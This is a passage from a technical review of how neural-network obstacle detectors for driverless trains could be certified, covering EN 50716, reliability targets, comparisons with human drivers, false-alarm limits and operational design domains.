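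Most neural-network detectors can be deterministic, although people often cite non-determinism as the reason they are hard to fit to the standard. Once developers freeze the weights, the network performs the same multiplications and additions every time, so the same image gives the same result. Some parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences, but developers can fix the order. If a network goes on learning in service, its weights change and the same image may later give a different result. Dmitriev and colleagues leave such networks out of their analysis.

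A deterministic detector can still be wrong. The toy network trained without snow will miss the person in the dark coat every time. To find such errors in advance, a tester needs to know the right output, and for most software the specification provides it. The formula for braking distance, v² / 2a, gives 286 m for a train at 20 m/s that decelerates at 0.7 m/s². A tester can calculate the right answer for any other speed in the same way.

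There is no formula for deciding from pixel values whether an image contains a person. Developers have only labelled images, and each label gives the right answer for that image alone.

Developers can write requirements about the world, such as that the system must report every person over a metre tall in the train's path within 200 m in daylight. A tester can check this at the trackside with an actor. The network's arithmetic is also exactly defined. But no specification connects the requirement to the arithmetic by stating which patterns of pixels count as a person.

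This gap also makes a standard method of reducing the number of tests less reliable. At SIL 1 to 4, EN 50716 highly recommends that testers group inputs that the software should treat alike and then test at the edges of each group. If the software must act above 40 km/h, tests at 39, 40 and 41 km/h can stand for all other speeds, because the code compares the speed with one number. If testers group images of people in daylight, a network can detect the person in one image and miss the person in the next, so a successful test on one image is weak evidence about the others.

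The early hand-written detectors recognised obstacles poorly, but they would fit the standard much better than a trained network because an engineer could trace their thresholds to design decisions and testers could cover the branches in their code. Following EN 50716 gives good reason to believe that software meets its specification, but this is of limited use when nobody can write an adequate one.

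### What engineers can still certify conventionally

The weights are only one part of an obstacle detector, and engineers can check most of the rest in the usual way.

| Part | What engineers can check it against | Do conventional methods work? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing platform, including operating system and drivers | Requirements for timing, memory and fault handling | Yes |
| Inference code, which runs the trained network | The arithmetic that the network defines | Yes |
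| Interfaces to the cameras and the train's control system | Permitted values, formats and time limits | Yes |
| Hand-written braking logic | Formulas and written rules | Yes |
| Storage and loading of the weights | The approved file | Yes |
| Values of the weights | Labelled examples only | No |

Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the finished network as the detailed requirements for the inference code, since it defines exactly which numbers to multiply and add. A programmer writes code that carries out these steps, and a tester checks its output against a separate calculation. This can show that the computer on the train reproduces the network's results faithfully, including any mistakes.

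Interfaces restrict how much a faulty network can affect the rest of the system. The standard requires developers to define how software behaves at and beyond the limits of each value's permitted range. If the detector reports an obstacle at −30 m, for instance, the receiving software can reject the message and treat the detector as faulty. But it cannot tell that a report of a clear track is wrong when someone is standing on it, because that report is plausible.

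The detector may also share a computer with software of a higher integrity level, such as the braking software. CENELEC then requires developers to treat all the software as belonging to the highest level, unless they can show that the parts do not interfere with each other. For example, the network's software must not overwrite data that the braking software uses or take so much processor time that the braking software responds late. With that evidence, developers need to apply the strict methods only to the braking software.

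According to Annex C, building a model and writing the algorithm that trains it are conventional software engineering, and developers must follow the relevant requirements of EN 50716 if the application has to meet a SIL. But a correctly written training program can still produce a poor detector if the training images are poor.

How much this matters depends on the integrity level. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network could meet every objective for low-criticality aircraft software, mainly because the aircraft standard does not require detailed traceability at that level. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, later presented a system for recognising runway signs as certifiable one level higher. For rail, Thomas and Conrad expect that a single network with very small operating domains and carefully controlled training data could reach something like basic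 integrity, or perhaps an initial safety integrity level. They consider this too low for most safety-critical uses unless other parts of the system compensate for the network's errors.

### The draft amendment of 2026

In April 2026, CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment to EN 50716 that deals with AI. The foreword to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) states that the amendment introduces no new technical requirements and is mainly meant to provide guidance. BSI's *Railway Applications*, the British notice of the project, explains that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields were still at an early stage, so the committee limited itself to broadly editorial changes to clear up misunderstandings.

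Most of the new material concerns AI tools that help people develop software, for example by drafting code or suggesting tests. The draft text in *Railway Applications*, an iTeh Standards catalogue entry, advises developers to record the versions of any changing models and data behind these tools, and to consider keeping local copies so they can reproduce their results later. It also clarifies that Table A.3 covers the architecture of functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code.

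The "not recommended" entry would therefore not apply to braking software that a developer drafted with a language model, but it would still apply to a trained network that detects people on the track. This difference is justified because people can read the drafted code, trace it to requirements and test it like any other code, but they cannot do this with the detector's weights.

The enquiry, in which CENELEC's members comment on the draft, closed on 26 June 2026. In November, a catalogue entry for CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) still listed the amendment as in development, and iTeh Standards forecasts publication on 25 April 2027. *Improving the EN Development Process*, from CENELEC's sister organisation CEN, describes new rules that could shorten the process and that phase in from late 2026. Under these rules, a draft that passes its enquiry normally goes straight to publication,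 and members vote again only if the committee has made technical changes. It is unclear whether the rules will apply to the amendment.

Publishing the draft would change little for obstacle detection. The draft keeps the "not recommended" entry and repeats the four hard problems in almost the same words. It drops a sentence from 2023 that said only industries without rigorous software verification were building AI into their products. A supplier that wants to use a trained network at SIL 1 or above will still have to write its own rationale, without an agreed substitute for traceability to the weights or for code coverage. The assessor will have no agreed criteria for judging that rationale.

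## How reliable must obstacle detection be?

Every trained detector will miss some obstacles, so an assessor needs to know how many misses are acceptable. No law or standard sets a limit. Researchers have proposed several limits, which differ by factors of ten or more. Some are expressed as misses per hour of running, and others as the share of obstacles missed.

A target has to cover three safety goals, which Thomas and Conrad take from earlier German work. The system must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train will pass through. It must recognise people in that space or close enough for the train's suction to pull them in. It must also avoid unjustified emergency braking, a goal that conflicts with the other two.

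### Why there is no ready-made figure

No code of practice sets a reliability target. Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry, though they think some existing railway rules could support a risk estimate.

Driverless metros are a poor reference system because a train on a closed track almost never meets a person, so Thomas and Conrad would carry over only selected metro objectives. A developer's remaining options are to estimate the risk explicitly or to compare the detector with a human driver.

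### Estimating the risk

Thomas and Conrad summarise a risk estimate for German main lines by Braband and colleagues. Germany has too little data for a fully numerical estimate, so analysts use a scoring method. They assign each possible failure to an accident category, give credit for any barriers that could still prevent the accident, and read the required failure rate from a matrix. Braband and colleagues arrived at SIL 1 for some automated driving functions and, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The tolerable failure rates for these two levels differ by a factor of 100.

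For slow freight trains at grade 4, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* adopts a limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The justification is that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. This is true of the people on board, but a freight train is as dangerous as any other to a person on the track, and most people killed in railway accidents are outside the train.

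According to Thomas and Conrad, the German project safe.trAIn extended the analysis by Braband and colleagues and expressed its target differently, as a 1% probability of failure on demand. A "demand" here is an occasion when a dangerous obstacle is present, so the detector may miss one such obstacle in 100.

### Converting between hours and demands

A target per demand and a target per hour are linked by how often dangerous obstacles appear:

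dangerous misses per hour = dangerous obstacles per hour × probability of missing one

Suppose a train meets one dangerous obstacle in 10,000 hours and misses 1% of them. It then has 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, which is at the strict end of SIL 1. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have about five dangerous misses a year. The result changes greatly with the assumed number of obstacles:

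| Dangerous obstacles | Misses per hour if the detector misses 1% | Share it may miss to meet 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 830,000 |
| One in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100 |

The first row uses the rate assumed in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which also counts occasions when fog or a covered lens degrades the images. For comparison, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, studied a European regional network with about 140 trains in service, which recorded 921 accidents in roughly two years. If each train runs 7.5 hours a day, as they assume, that is about one accident every 830 train hours. The rate would be much lower if it counted only people and road vehicles, because the records also include wild animals, fallen trees and stones thrown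 at trains.

A 1% target therefore defines a level of safety only once somebody states how often obstacles appear and which ones count. The same detector could meet an hourly limit on a quiet line and exceed it on a suburban line where people often cut across the track. Developers still need a figure per demand, because they can measure it by putting obstacles in front of a detector and counting the misses, whereas an hourly rate also depends on the line.

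### How well do drivers detect obstacles?

Comparing the detector with drivers seems to avoid the problem of counting obstacles, since both would face the same ones, but it still requires measuring how well drivers detect them.

One approach assumes a human error rate of 10⁻³ per hour. Thomas and Conrad call this simplistic and note that it would lead to comparatively demanding targets. An hourly rate is also a poor fit because human error probabilities normally apply to a task, as Tagiew and Balaji explain. If a dangerous obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, even a driver who missed every one would make only 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, which is below the assumed rate. If the figure instead meant one missed obstacle in 1,000, it would be ten times stricter than safe.trAIn's 1%.

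Lahneche and colleagues tried to measure drivers' performance from accidents. Because avoided collisions are not recorded, they assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night, when headlights show only 100 to 150 m of track, or in curves, where the view is blocked. Every obstacle in those conditions then leads to a recorded accident, so the accident rate equals the rate at which obstacles appear. If obstacles are equally common in daylight on straight track, any lower accident rate there must be due to drivers stopping in time.

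Of the 921 accidents, 611 had usable times and locations. The researchers compared where these happened with where the trains ran:

| | Daylight and straight track | Night or curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of train running | 41.55% | 58.45% |
| Share of accidents | 33.72% | 66.28% |
| Accidents relative to running | 0.81 | 1.13 |

Dividing 0.81 by 1.13 gives about 0.72, so there were about 28% fewer accidents in good visibility than expected from the obstacle rate. Lahneche and colleagues conclude that drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.7% to 39.8%. They assume that drivers avoid none in other conditions, so their overall estimate is 12%.

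The interval covers only the uncertainty from the number of accidents, and the assumptions could shift the result further in either direction. The researchers counted track with a radius of less than 10 km as curved. A curve with a 10 km radius moves the track only 8 m sideways over 400 m, so on open land a driver can often see well along it. If drivers stop in time on some of these curves, the study underestimates how many obstacles there are and therefore how many collisions drivers avoid. But wild animals were among the most frequent causes of accidents, and deer move mostly at dusk and at night. Extra animals at night would make the study overestimate how well drivers avoid collisions by day.

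The study also does not account for differences in line speed or for drivers making collisions less severe by braking. Four of its six authors work at Futurail, a company that develops technology for driverless trains and would benefit from a low benchmark. They do publish the full calculation and call for further research to validate their assumptions.

Rosić and colleagues, relying mainly on Danish records, reached a very different figure and found that over 93% of dangerous events with moving obstacles were avoided collisions. In 2019 Denmark recorded more than 1,200 risky events involving people or level crossings, against 13 serious and 186 minor accidents related to obstacles. The two results are compatible because Lahneche and colleagues consider only obstacles that require the train to stop. The Danish figures also count a collision as avoided when a pedestrian hears the horn and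 steps off the track, even if the pedestrian would have done so without the horn.

Drivers avoid 12%, 28% or 93% of collisions, depending on the definition. A developer who wants a detector to perform as well as drivers has to state which of these figures it will match.

### Experiments with drivers

Experiments avoid the gaps in accident records because the researcher knows when each obstacle appeared. In *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested 43 qualified drivers in two German simulators. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm high, appeared on or beside the track about 800 m ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. They reacted faster to larger cubes, to brighter ones and at higher speeds. Results were inconclusive for the effect of the train protection system, which determines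 how much a driver must look at cab displays.

*When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed results for 25 drivers in one of the simulators. The median reaction time was 1.45 seconds for large cubes and 4.91 seconds for small ones. At 100 km/h, the median was 2.29 seconds. The train covers 64 m in that time, so a typical driver reacted with well over 700 m to spare.

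Other methods give much shorter distances. The table sets this simulator result beside measurements that Tagiew and Balaji collected:

| Evidence | Obstacle | Distance at detection |
|---|---|---|
| German simulator, 100 km/h | Cube | About 735 m, from the median reaction time |
| German field tests, daylight | Person in a safety jacket | 400 m (median) |
| German field tests, daylight | Person without one | 240 m (median) |
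| Russian field tests, good visibility | Adult-sized target | 323 m (mean) |
| Russian field tests, good visibility | Child-sized target | 186 m (mean) |
| Japanese accident statistics | Fallen tree | 60 m (median) |
| Japanese accident statistics | Fallen rock | 30 m (median) |

The results vary partly because the obstacles differ, but the methods also bias them in predictable directions. Accident statistics make drivers look worse because they leave out obstacles that drivers saw early enough to stop for. Simulators make drivers look better. On one simulated route, drivers met eight cubes in about 35 minutes and knew more were coming, whereas a driver in service may go months without meeting a dangerous obstacle.

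The simulator data also lack the number most needed to set a safety target, which is how often drivers fail to notice an obstacle. Tagiew and Balaji note that neither the project report nor the cleaned data show how many cubes the drivers missed, and they suggest deriving this from the raw data or running further experiments. So far, the data show only how quickly drivers react to the obstacles they notice.

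In July 2025, Germany's standards institute published DIN SPEC 91516, a 45-page document on human performance in train driving, to give such measurements a common basis (DIN, 2025). A consortium wrote it under a procedure that does not require all interested parties to take part, so it carries less weight than a full standard. It covers main lines, metros and trams. It lists the driver's functions that a machine would have to take over and describes ways to measure performance in each.

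For collisions, DIN gives developers agreed measures for comparing driver performance: failures per demand, failures per hour, reaction time, distance to the obstacle and the rate of avoided accidents. It also presents sample measurements from human reliability analysis, field experiments and accident statistics. But it expressly does not set the performance values that a driverless train would need for authorisation.

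### Would matching a driver be enough?

EU law appears to allow a target based on human drivers' performance. Rosić and colleagues base their driver benchmark on the rail safety directive, whose basic objective is to preserve the existing level of safety. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French rail safety authority similarly describe the law's fundamental principle as keeping the railway's overall level of safety from falling.

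Using the driver as a formal reference system is harder, because a reference must resemble the new system. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver can qualify, and they report a consensus that colour cameras are similar enough to the human eye. If the detector's inputs differ too much, the developer has to use another reference system or another way of accepting the risk. This could complicate approval for detectors that rely on lidar or radar, even though these sensors may make the detectors safer. Operating conditions must be similar too, so it is doubtful whether a German applicant could rely on Japanese or Russian measurements.

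Keeping the total number of accidents the same may not satisfy the law either. The EU sets separate safety targets for level-crossing accidents and for people struck by trains, and Rosić and colleagues expect a detector to meet these individual targets as well as the general one. On their reading, preventing ten deaths at level crossings would not offset ten more deaths elsewhere on the line.

They also treat recognition and equipment failure separately. A detector should recognise obstacles at least as well as a driver does, but its electronics should meet the same integrity level as other on-board control equipment. A supplier therefore could not use the fact that drivers sometimes fall ill to justify an unreliable power supply.

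Public acceptance is more uncertain. Thomas and Conrad suggest that data on drivers and on obstacle frequency could substantially lower the targets if authorities and the public accept the argument, but they offer no evidence that the public would. The public might well resist. When a train hits someone at night, few people blame the driver for failing to see beyond the headlights. Rosić and colleagues note that without a driver, responsibility moves to the design and approval of the system. Investigators could then ask why the supplier had not fitted a better thermal camera, and the victim's family may not be satisfied to hear that a driver would also have hit him.

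Despite the low figure, Lahneche and colleagues want detectors to match drivers at longer ranges, so that trains at least slow down before an impact. They also want highly reliable equipment for detecting that a collision has happened. The figure is low more because of the physics of braking than because of drivers' inattention, and a machine that detected obstacles from further away could do better than any driver.

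### What counts as a miss?

To be usable, a target of 1% must also include a distance or time at which the detector has to report the obstacle. A train at 120 km/h needs about 800 m to stop. If any report before impact counted as a success, a detector that finds 99% of people at 240 m would meet the target, but the train would still hit every person who did not move. If the detector had to report people at 800 m, the same target would require far more than drivers achieve.

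It must also specify which errors matter. Boucault and colleagues describe a simplified detector with six possible outputs: human, animal, tree, rock, smoke or no obstacle. The train makes an emergency stop for the first four, but for smoke it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed to get clear of a possible fire. Mistaking a person for a tree is harmless here because the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could kill them. An overall accuracy score counts both errors equally, so Boucault and colleagues want the safety demonstration to concentrate on errors that change what the train does.

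### From single images to whole encounters

Developers usually score a trained network image by image, but safety depends on how it performs over each encounter with an obstacle. An encounter begins when the obstacle comes into view and ends when the train stops, passes the obstacle or hits it. A camera may take hundreds of images in that time, and the detector does not have to recognise the obstacle in all of them.

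A network's errors in successive images are correlated because the images are nearly the same. A person in a dark coat against a dark embankment looks much the same a tenth of a second later, and whatever caused the first miss is likely to cause the next one. If the errors were independent, even a mediocre network would be extremely safe, since one that missed an obstacle in 10% of images would miss it in ten successive images only once in 10¹⁰ tries.

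Suppose a tester stages encounters with 100 people and takes 100 images of each, at ten images a second. The network misses 100 of the 10,000 images, so it scores 99%. Suppose also that the train can stop in time only if the network recognises the person at least once in the first ten images. The result depends on how the missed images are distributed:

| Which images the network misses | People it detects too late |
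|---|---|
| One image of each person | 0 of 100 |
| All 100 images of one person | 1 of 100 |
| The first ten images of ten people | 10 of 100 |

The image score is 99% in every row, but the share of failed encounters ranges from zero to 10%. The last row is quite plausible, because people are smallest and hardest to recognise when they first come into view. The tester therefore has to count encounters, because an image score cannot show whether a detector meets a 1% target per demand.

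*Probabilistic Risk Assessment* mixes the two measures by using published error rates for image classification, of 2% or more, as the probability that one channel misses an obstacle on demand. With an error rate of 4%, it calculates that a two-channel module has a 0.16% chance of a dangerous miss. At two demands a day, that is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour (the printed figure of 6 × 10⁻⁵ does not follow from the inputs). Whether 4% is too high or too low for a whole encounter depends on how the errors cluster, which a classification score does not measure.

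### The false-alarm budget

False alarms need a limit too. At ten images a second, even one false alarm per million images would cause an unneeded stop about every 28 hours of running. The fleet of 1,000 trains would make about 180,000 such stops a year. If a dangerous obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours of running, there would be about 360 unneeded stops for every real obstacle.

Railway engineers traditionally resolve doubt by assuming the worst case, but Rosić and colleagues warn that this has limits in obstacle detection. Emergency braking can itself derail a train, and a train without staff takes far longer to get moving again. Drivers avoid many stops by judging what they see. They usually just sound the horn for a track worker, who is trained to step clear, but brake early for a small child. They worry less about a car leaving a level crossing than about one racing towards it. A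 detector that cannot make these distinctions will stop the train when a driver would rightly continue.

Correlation between errors also changes this calculation. If false alarms come in bursts of ten successive images, a rate of one per million images causes one stop every 280 hours instead of every 28. But the usual remedy of waiting until several images agree removes only isolated errors. A shadow that looks like a person for two seconds will pass the check, and it may stop every train that comes by on a sunny afternoon.

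Thomas and Conrad include unjustified braking among the safety goals but give no figure for it, so an operator has to work one out from the delays it can tolerate. If the operator accepts one unneeded stop per train per year, and each train runs 5,000 hours a year, the detector may cause at most one such stop per 180 million images.

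## How are the permitted operating conditions defined?

A target such as "miss at most 1% of dangerous obstacles" means little without the conditions in which it applies, because a detector that meets it on straight track at noon may fail badly on a wet night. Developers list these conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), which covers the speeds, weather, light, types of line and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work.

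The idea of an operational design domain comes from self-driving cars. A German specification of May 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, adapts it to railways. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the specification gives ten purposes for such a domain and argues that they would suit any AI system, not only vehicles.

### A substitute for the missing specification

No specification states which patterns of pixels count as a person. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) conclude in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)*, the final report of a German project on testing AI for railways, that nobody can describe correct obstacle detection mathematically. They therefore formally modelled only the system around the network, including the braking decision, and assessed the network itself with tests and robustness checks.

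The ODD states the conditions in which the detector must recognise a person, though not how to do so, and those tests must cover these conditions. If the ODD is daylight without fog, at up to 80 km/h, developers can check whether their training images include noon and dusk, and dry and wet ballast. Testers can measure how often the detector misses a person in each condition, and an assessor can ask for any results that are absent. Thomas and Conrad consider the ODD an important part of the requirements for recognition.

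A narrower domain makes the detector's task easier but the train less useful. If tests show that a detector performs poorly in inner cities, engineers can exclude them from the domain, but the train then needs a driver there.

Excluding a condition from the definition only works if the operator controls that condition or can respond to it. An operator can keep trains off a line or stop them in fog, but omitting children from the list of objects doesn't keep them off the track. If something missing from the list does turn up on the line, it is still a hazard, and nobody has tested for it.

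### Conditions on a railway

A domain for obstacle detection would cover at least these attributes:

| Attribute | Example values | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Line type | Depot, branch line, main line, high-speed line | Affects speeds, curves and how often people are on the track |
| Speed | Up to 25, 40, 80 or 120 km/h | Sets the distance at which the detector must report |
| Curvature | Straight, gentle, tight | Hides the track ahead and makes it harder to assign objects to a track |
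| Tunnels | None, short, long | Light changes abruptly at the entrance and exit |
| Platforms | None, empty, crowded | People stand close to the train's path for good reason |
| Level crossings | None, with barriers, without barriers | Road vehicles and pedestrians cross the track |
| Vegetation | Cleared, bushes, overhanging branches | Hides people and can itself look like an obstacle |
| Light | Day, dusk, night, low sun | Changes contrast and can dazzle cameras |
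| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow | Shortens the range of sensors and dirties lenses |
| Object type | Adult, child, animal, car, fallen tree | Size, shape and heat differ |

The attributes depend on one another. For example, high-speed lines have no tight curves, and low sun does not occur at midnight. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun, that turns a weakness of the detector into dangerous behaviour.

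### Easier and harder than the road

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a model for automatic trains to show that a train's surroundings are simpler to describe than a car's. Road engineers commonly describe a driving scene in six layers. Wiesbrock simplifies this scheme because rail detection concentrates on the clearance gauge, the space close to the track. The model describes a route as a list of segments joined by transition curves, each segment with a length, a curve radius and a direction, and leaves out gradients. It locates a signal by its distance along the track, its distance to the side and its height.

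Because a train cannot leave the rails, its operator can map every curve, signal and crossing beforehand, whereas a car can turn into a street that nobody has surveyed. Many railways also restrict access to the track. In an April 2025 keynote on the safe.trAIn project, Marc Zeller of Siemens ranked rail systems by how constrained their operating domains are, and reported that there was no driverless product yet for open regional lines.

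Obstacle detection is harder for trains than for cars because trains must detect obstacles from farther away. *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* lists recognising obstacles within braking distance as one of a rail system's tasks. At 120 km/h, that distance is about 800 m. From there, a person 1.7 m tall looks as small as a 1.5 mm mark at arm's length. A light haze that doesn't affect a car's cameras at 50 m can hide this person completely.

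Rail developers also have few recorded obstacles to learn from. Carmakers can extract test scenarios from large collections of recordings, but rail developers have to construct most of theirs from expert knowledge. Recording more ordinary journeys would add examples only slowly, because regional trains rarely meet an obstacle.

### Building and maintaining the description

Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) present a method for defining an ODD and maintaining it during development, and tried it on a fully automated rail system in the safe.trAIn project. The project used two separate documents. The taxonomy lists the attributes that can matter on any railway and their units, and the description gives the values for one application. For example, the taxonomy might contain "visibility, in metres", and the description for one branch line might require at least 500 m.

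The team first collected road standards, railway ontologies and system requirements. It drafted a structure around an example, then held workshops in which experts from the different disciplines said what they needed from the domain. After revising the draft, the team reduced it to what a first working version of the detector required and wrote the result in machine-readable form. Representatives of the expert groups continued to comment as the domain grew. The resulting taxonomy became the starting point for DIN DKE SPEC 99004, whose committee Fraunhofer IKS chaired.

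Software called the ODD Workbench manages the domain description much like program code, with versions and a history of changes. Engineers enter limits as true-or-false statements and actual situations as ranges or sets of options. The software can also translate the labels on training images into attributes of the domain. Engineers can then compare the labels with the domain description to find gaps, such as a domain that includes dusk when no image has that label.

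Weiß and colleagues use several kinds of evidence to argue that the domain is sufficiently complete and consistent. An argument for completeness can draw on the range of sources, the expert reviews and the comparison with data. Consistency is easier to check. For example, a description that permits 80 km/h with 100 m of visibility is inconsistent if the train needs almost 400 m to stop.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list "inadequate specification of ODD" first among the AI-specific problems that a safety case for a driverless regional train must address. They consider the method by Weiß and colleagues suitable for this, but Zeller helped develop it, so their assessment is not independent. The evidence also mostly concerns the process. A careful process makes omissions less likely, but twenty experts may all leave out wildfire smoke if none of them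 has seen a train run through it.

### Micro domains

Even "daylight, up to 80 km/h" covers very different scenes. Thomas and Conrad recommend very small domains, which Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) introduced as "micro ODDs" in *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*. One micro ODD might cover adults standing 150 to 200 m ahead on straight track, at dusk, in drizzle. Each has its own requirement and tests, and developers also confirm that the training data represent it properly.

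Schleiß and colleagues propose starting with the acceptable risk for the whole system and breaking it down into a numerical performance target for each trained component. They accept that nobody can test every cell fully, so they assign more tests to the riskiest cells. The method also relates the amount of testing and the confidence in its results to safety integrity levels.

Here is a simplified example with only three cells and invented figures:

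| Cell | Share of dangerous encounters | Share missed in the cell | Contribution to all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Dusk | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Night | 10% | 4% | 0.40% |

The detector misses 0.95% of all obstacles and so meets a 1% target. Night contributes the most misses although it has the fewest encounters, which is a reason to test it most. If the operator moves the detector to a line where 30% of encounters happen at night and 50% by day, the overall miss rate rises to 1.65% and the detector fails the target, which nobody could have predicted from the original overall rate alone.

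The drawback is the amount of data needed to fill the cells. Eight attributes with four values each produce 4⁸ = 65,536 cells. The RailGoerl24 dataset has 12,205 images, fewer than one for every five cells. None were taken at night, so if night is one of the four values for light, 16,384 cells have no images.

It is also unclear how small a cell should be. Wiesbrock would keep dividing cells until the detector is likely to fail equally often throughout each one, but admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. Smaller cells are more uniform, but each contains fewer test images.

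### Generating tests from an ontology

An ontology is a formal description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Roßbach and colleagues (2024) use one in a method for evaluating AI components on railways. Zeller and Schnitzer summarise the method as four activities: engineers specify the ontology and the ODD, generate test cases from them, evaluate the trained component and monitor it in service. Each activity supplies evidence for the safety case.

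Roßbach also worked on the KI-LOK project, which considered formal methods and measures of how much of a network the tests activate. Neither proved effective, according to the project's published record, *KI-LOK*. The project instead chose partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes and tests each class.

Wiesbrock, whose employer was a partner in the project, shows how an ontology supplies the classes. An engineer divides each continuous property into ranges, such as "very short", "short" and "long" for track segments. Picking one class for every property gives an abstract test case, for instance a regional line with a short, tight left-hand curve, a signal at medium distance, rain and a car on a crossing. Software then draws a number from each range, perhaps giving a segment of 180 m with a radius of 320 m. A simulator could render this scene, and because the software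 placed the car there, the tester would know the right answer without labelling anything. However, Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not demonstrate that the differences between synthetic and real images were under control.

### Covering every pair of values

Nobody will simulate 65,536 combinations several times each, let alone stage them beside a track. Software testers have long used a shortcut called pairwise coverage, which requires every value of one attribute to appear at least once with every value of every other attribute. The method is easiest to follow with three attributes that have two values each:

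| Test | Light | Weather | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Straight |
| 2 | Day | Fog | Curve |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Curve |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Straight |

There are eight possible combinations, and these four tests cover every pair of conditions, including night with fog, fog with a curve, and night with a curve.

The saving grows quickly with more attributes. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 448 pairs of values to cover. A single test covers 28, so at least 16 tests are necessary. A standard design from statistics covers all 448 in 32 tests, or one test for every 2,048 possible combinations.

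Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. No test in the small table combines night, fog and a curve, so a detector that fails only under that combination would pass all four tests. In the larger example there are 3,584 combinations of three values. Each test includes 56 of them, so 32 tests can cover at most 1,792, or half.

Conventional software often fails because of one or two input values, since a programmer wrote a condition about them. There is less reason to expect this of a trained network, whose output depends on the whole image. The network may detect a person in a dark coat at dusk, in rain or against a hedge, but miss that person when all three conditions occur together.

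Pairwise tests also give a misleading miss rate, because fog appears about as often in them as clear weather. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% if the test images are mostly of cats, 86% if they are mostly of dogs, and 90.7% if they match the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany.

Wiesbrock therefore assigns a probability to each class and draws test cases accordingly. Engineers enter how common each value is and how the attributes influence one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. In experiments on a simple example, even rough probabilities worked significantly better than combinatorial selection. However, such a sample contains few rare combinations, and some of these may be the most dangerous. Testers should use pairwise cases to look for weaknesses and a representative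 sample to estimate the miss rate.

### Leaving the domain

A train may start its journey within its domain and leave that domain on the way. Some boundaries are predictable from the map, which shows where a tunnel begins or where the approved line ends. The train also has data on its own speed and the time of sunset, but it has to measure the weather.

A detector that finds no obstacles in fog produces the same output as one facing an empty track, so the train needs separate evidence of how far its sensors can see. A visibility sensor could provide this, as could comparing what the sensors detect with the map. If the map shows a signal post 300 m ahead but the cameras and lidar don't detect it until it is 150 m away, their range has probably fallen to about 150 m.

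The train can then reduce its speed to suit. With the earlier assumptions of 0.7 m/s² deceleration and a two-second delay, these are the highest speeds at which it can stop within the distance it can see:

| Reliable detection distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 800 m | 116 km/h |
| 400 m | 80 km/h |
| 200 m | 55 km/h |
| 100 m | 38 km/h |
| 50 m | 25 km/h |

If fog thickens gradually, a train travelling at 80 km/h can slow to 55 km/h before its detection range drops to 200 m, but it can't if it runs into a dense bank of fog. It would then hit someone standing 200 m ahead at about 60 km/h, even if the detector reported them immediately. The train therefore has to start slowing before it reaches the limit, which requires a forecast, a report from the train in front or a permanent margin in its speed.

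Research on road vehicles has produced several ways to manage such changes. Koopman's US patent application, *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness While Ensuring the Safety* (2021), divides a vehicle's domain into micro-ODDs, each with its own safety limits. *Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (2022) also uses small domains, and lets the vehicle adapt its driving smoothly as conditions change. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* proposes strategies, for two attributes, to keep the vehicle from leaving its domain.

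If no speed is supported in the current conditions, the train must stop or hand over control to an attendant or a control centre. Unlike a car, it can't pull over to let others pass. If it is about to enter a tunnel, it should stop before the entrance or continue to the far side. The safety case has to specify these choices in advance. Fraunhofer IKS recommends keeping separate views of the conditions that are possible, expected and currently supported. Any condition that is expected on a line but not supported will regularly force the train to stop or hand over control.

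### Can a list of conditions be complete?

A train may also meet a condition missing from the list. Wiesbrock considers it impossible to list every driving situation. Zeller and Schnitzer are unsure whether the method of Roßbach and colleagues leads to a complete safety case. They have the same doubt about a published safety case for a pedestrian detector in cars, which needed a huge safety argument even for a very restricted domain.

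A tester can show that the tests cover every combination of the listed attributes, but not that the list is complete. If nobody listed wildfire smoke, 100% coverage gives no information about how well the system detects obstacles in smoke.

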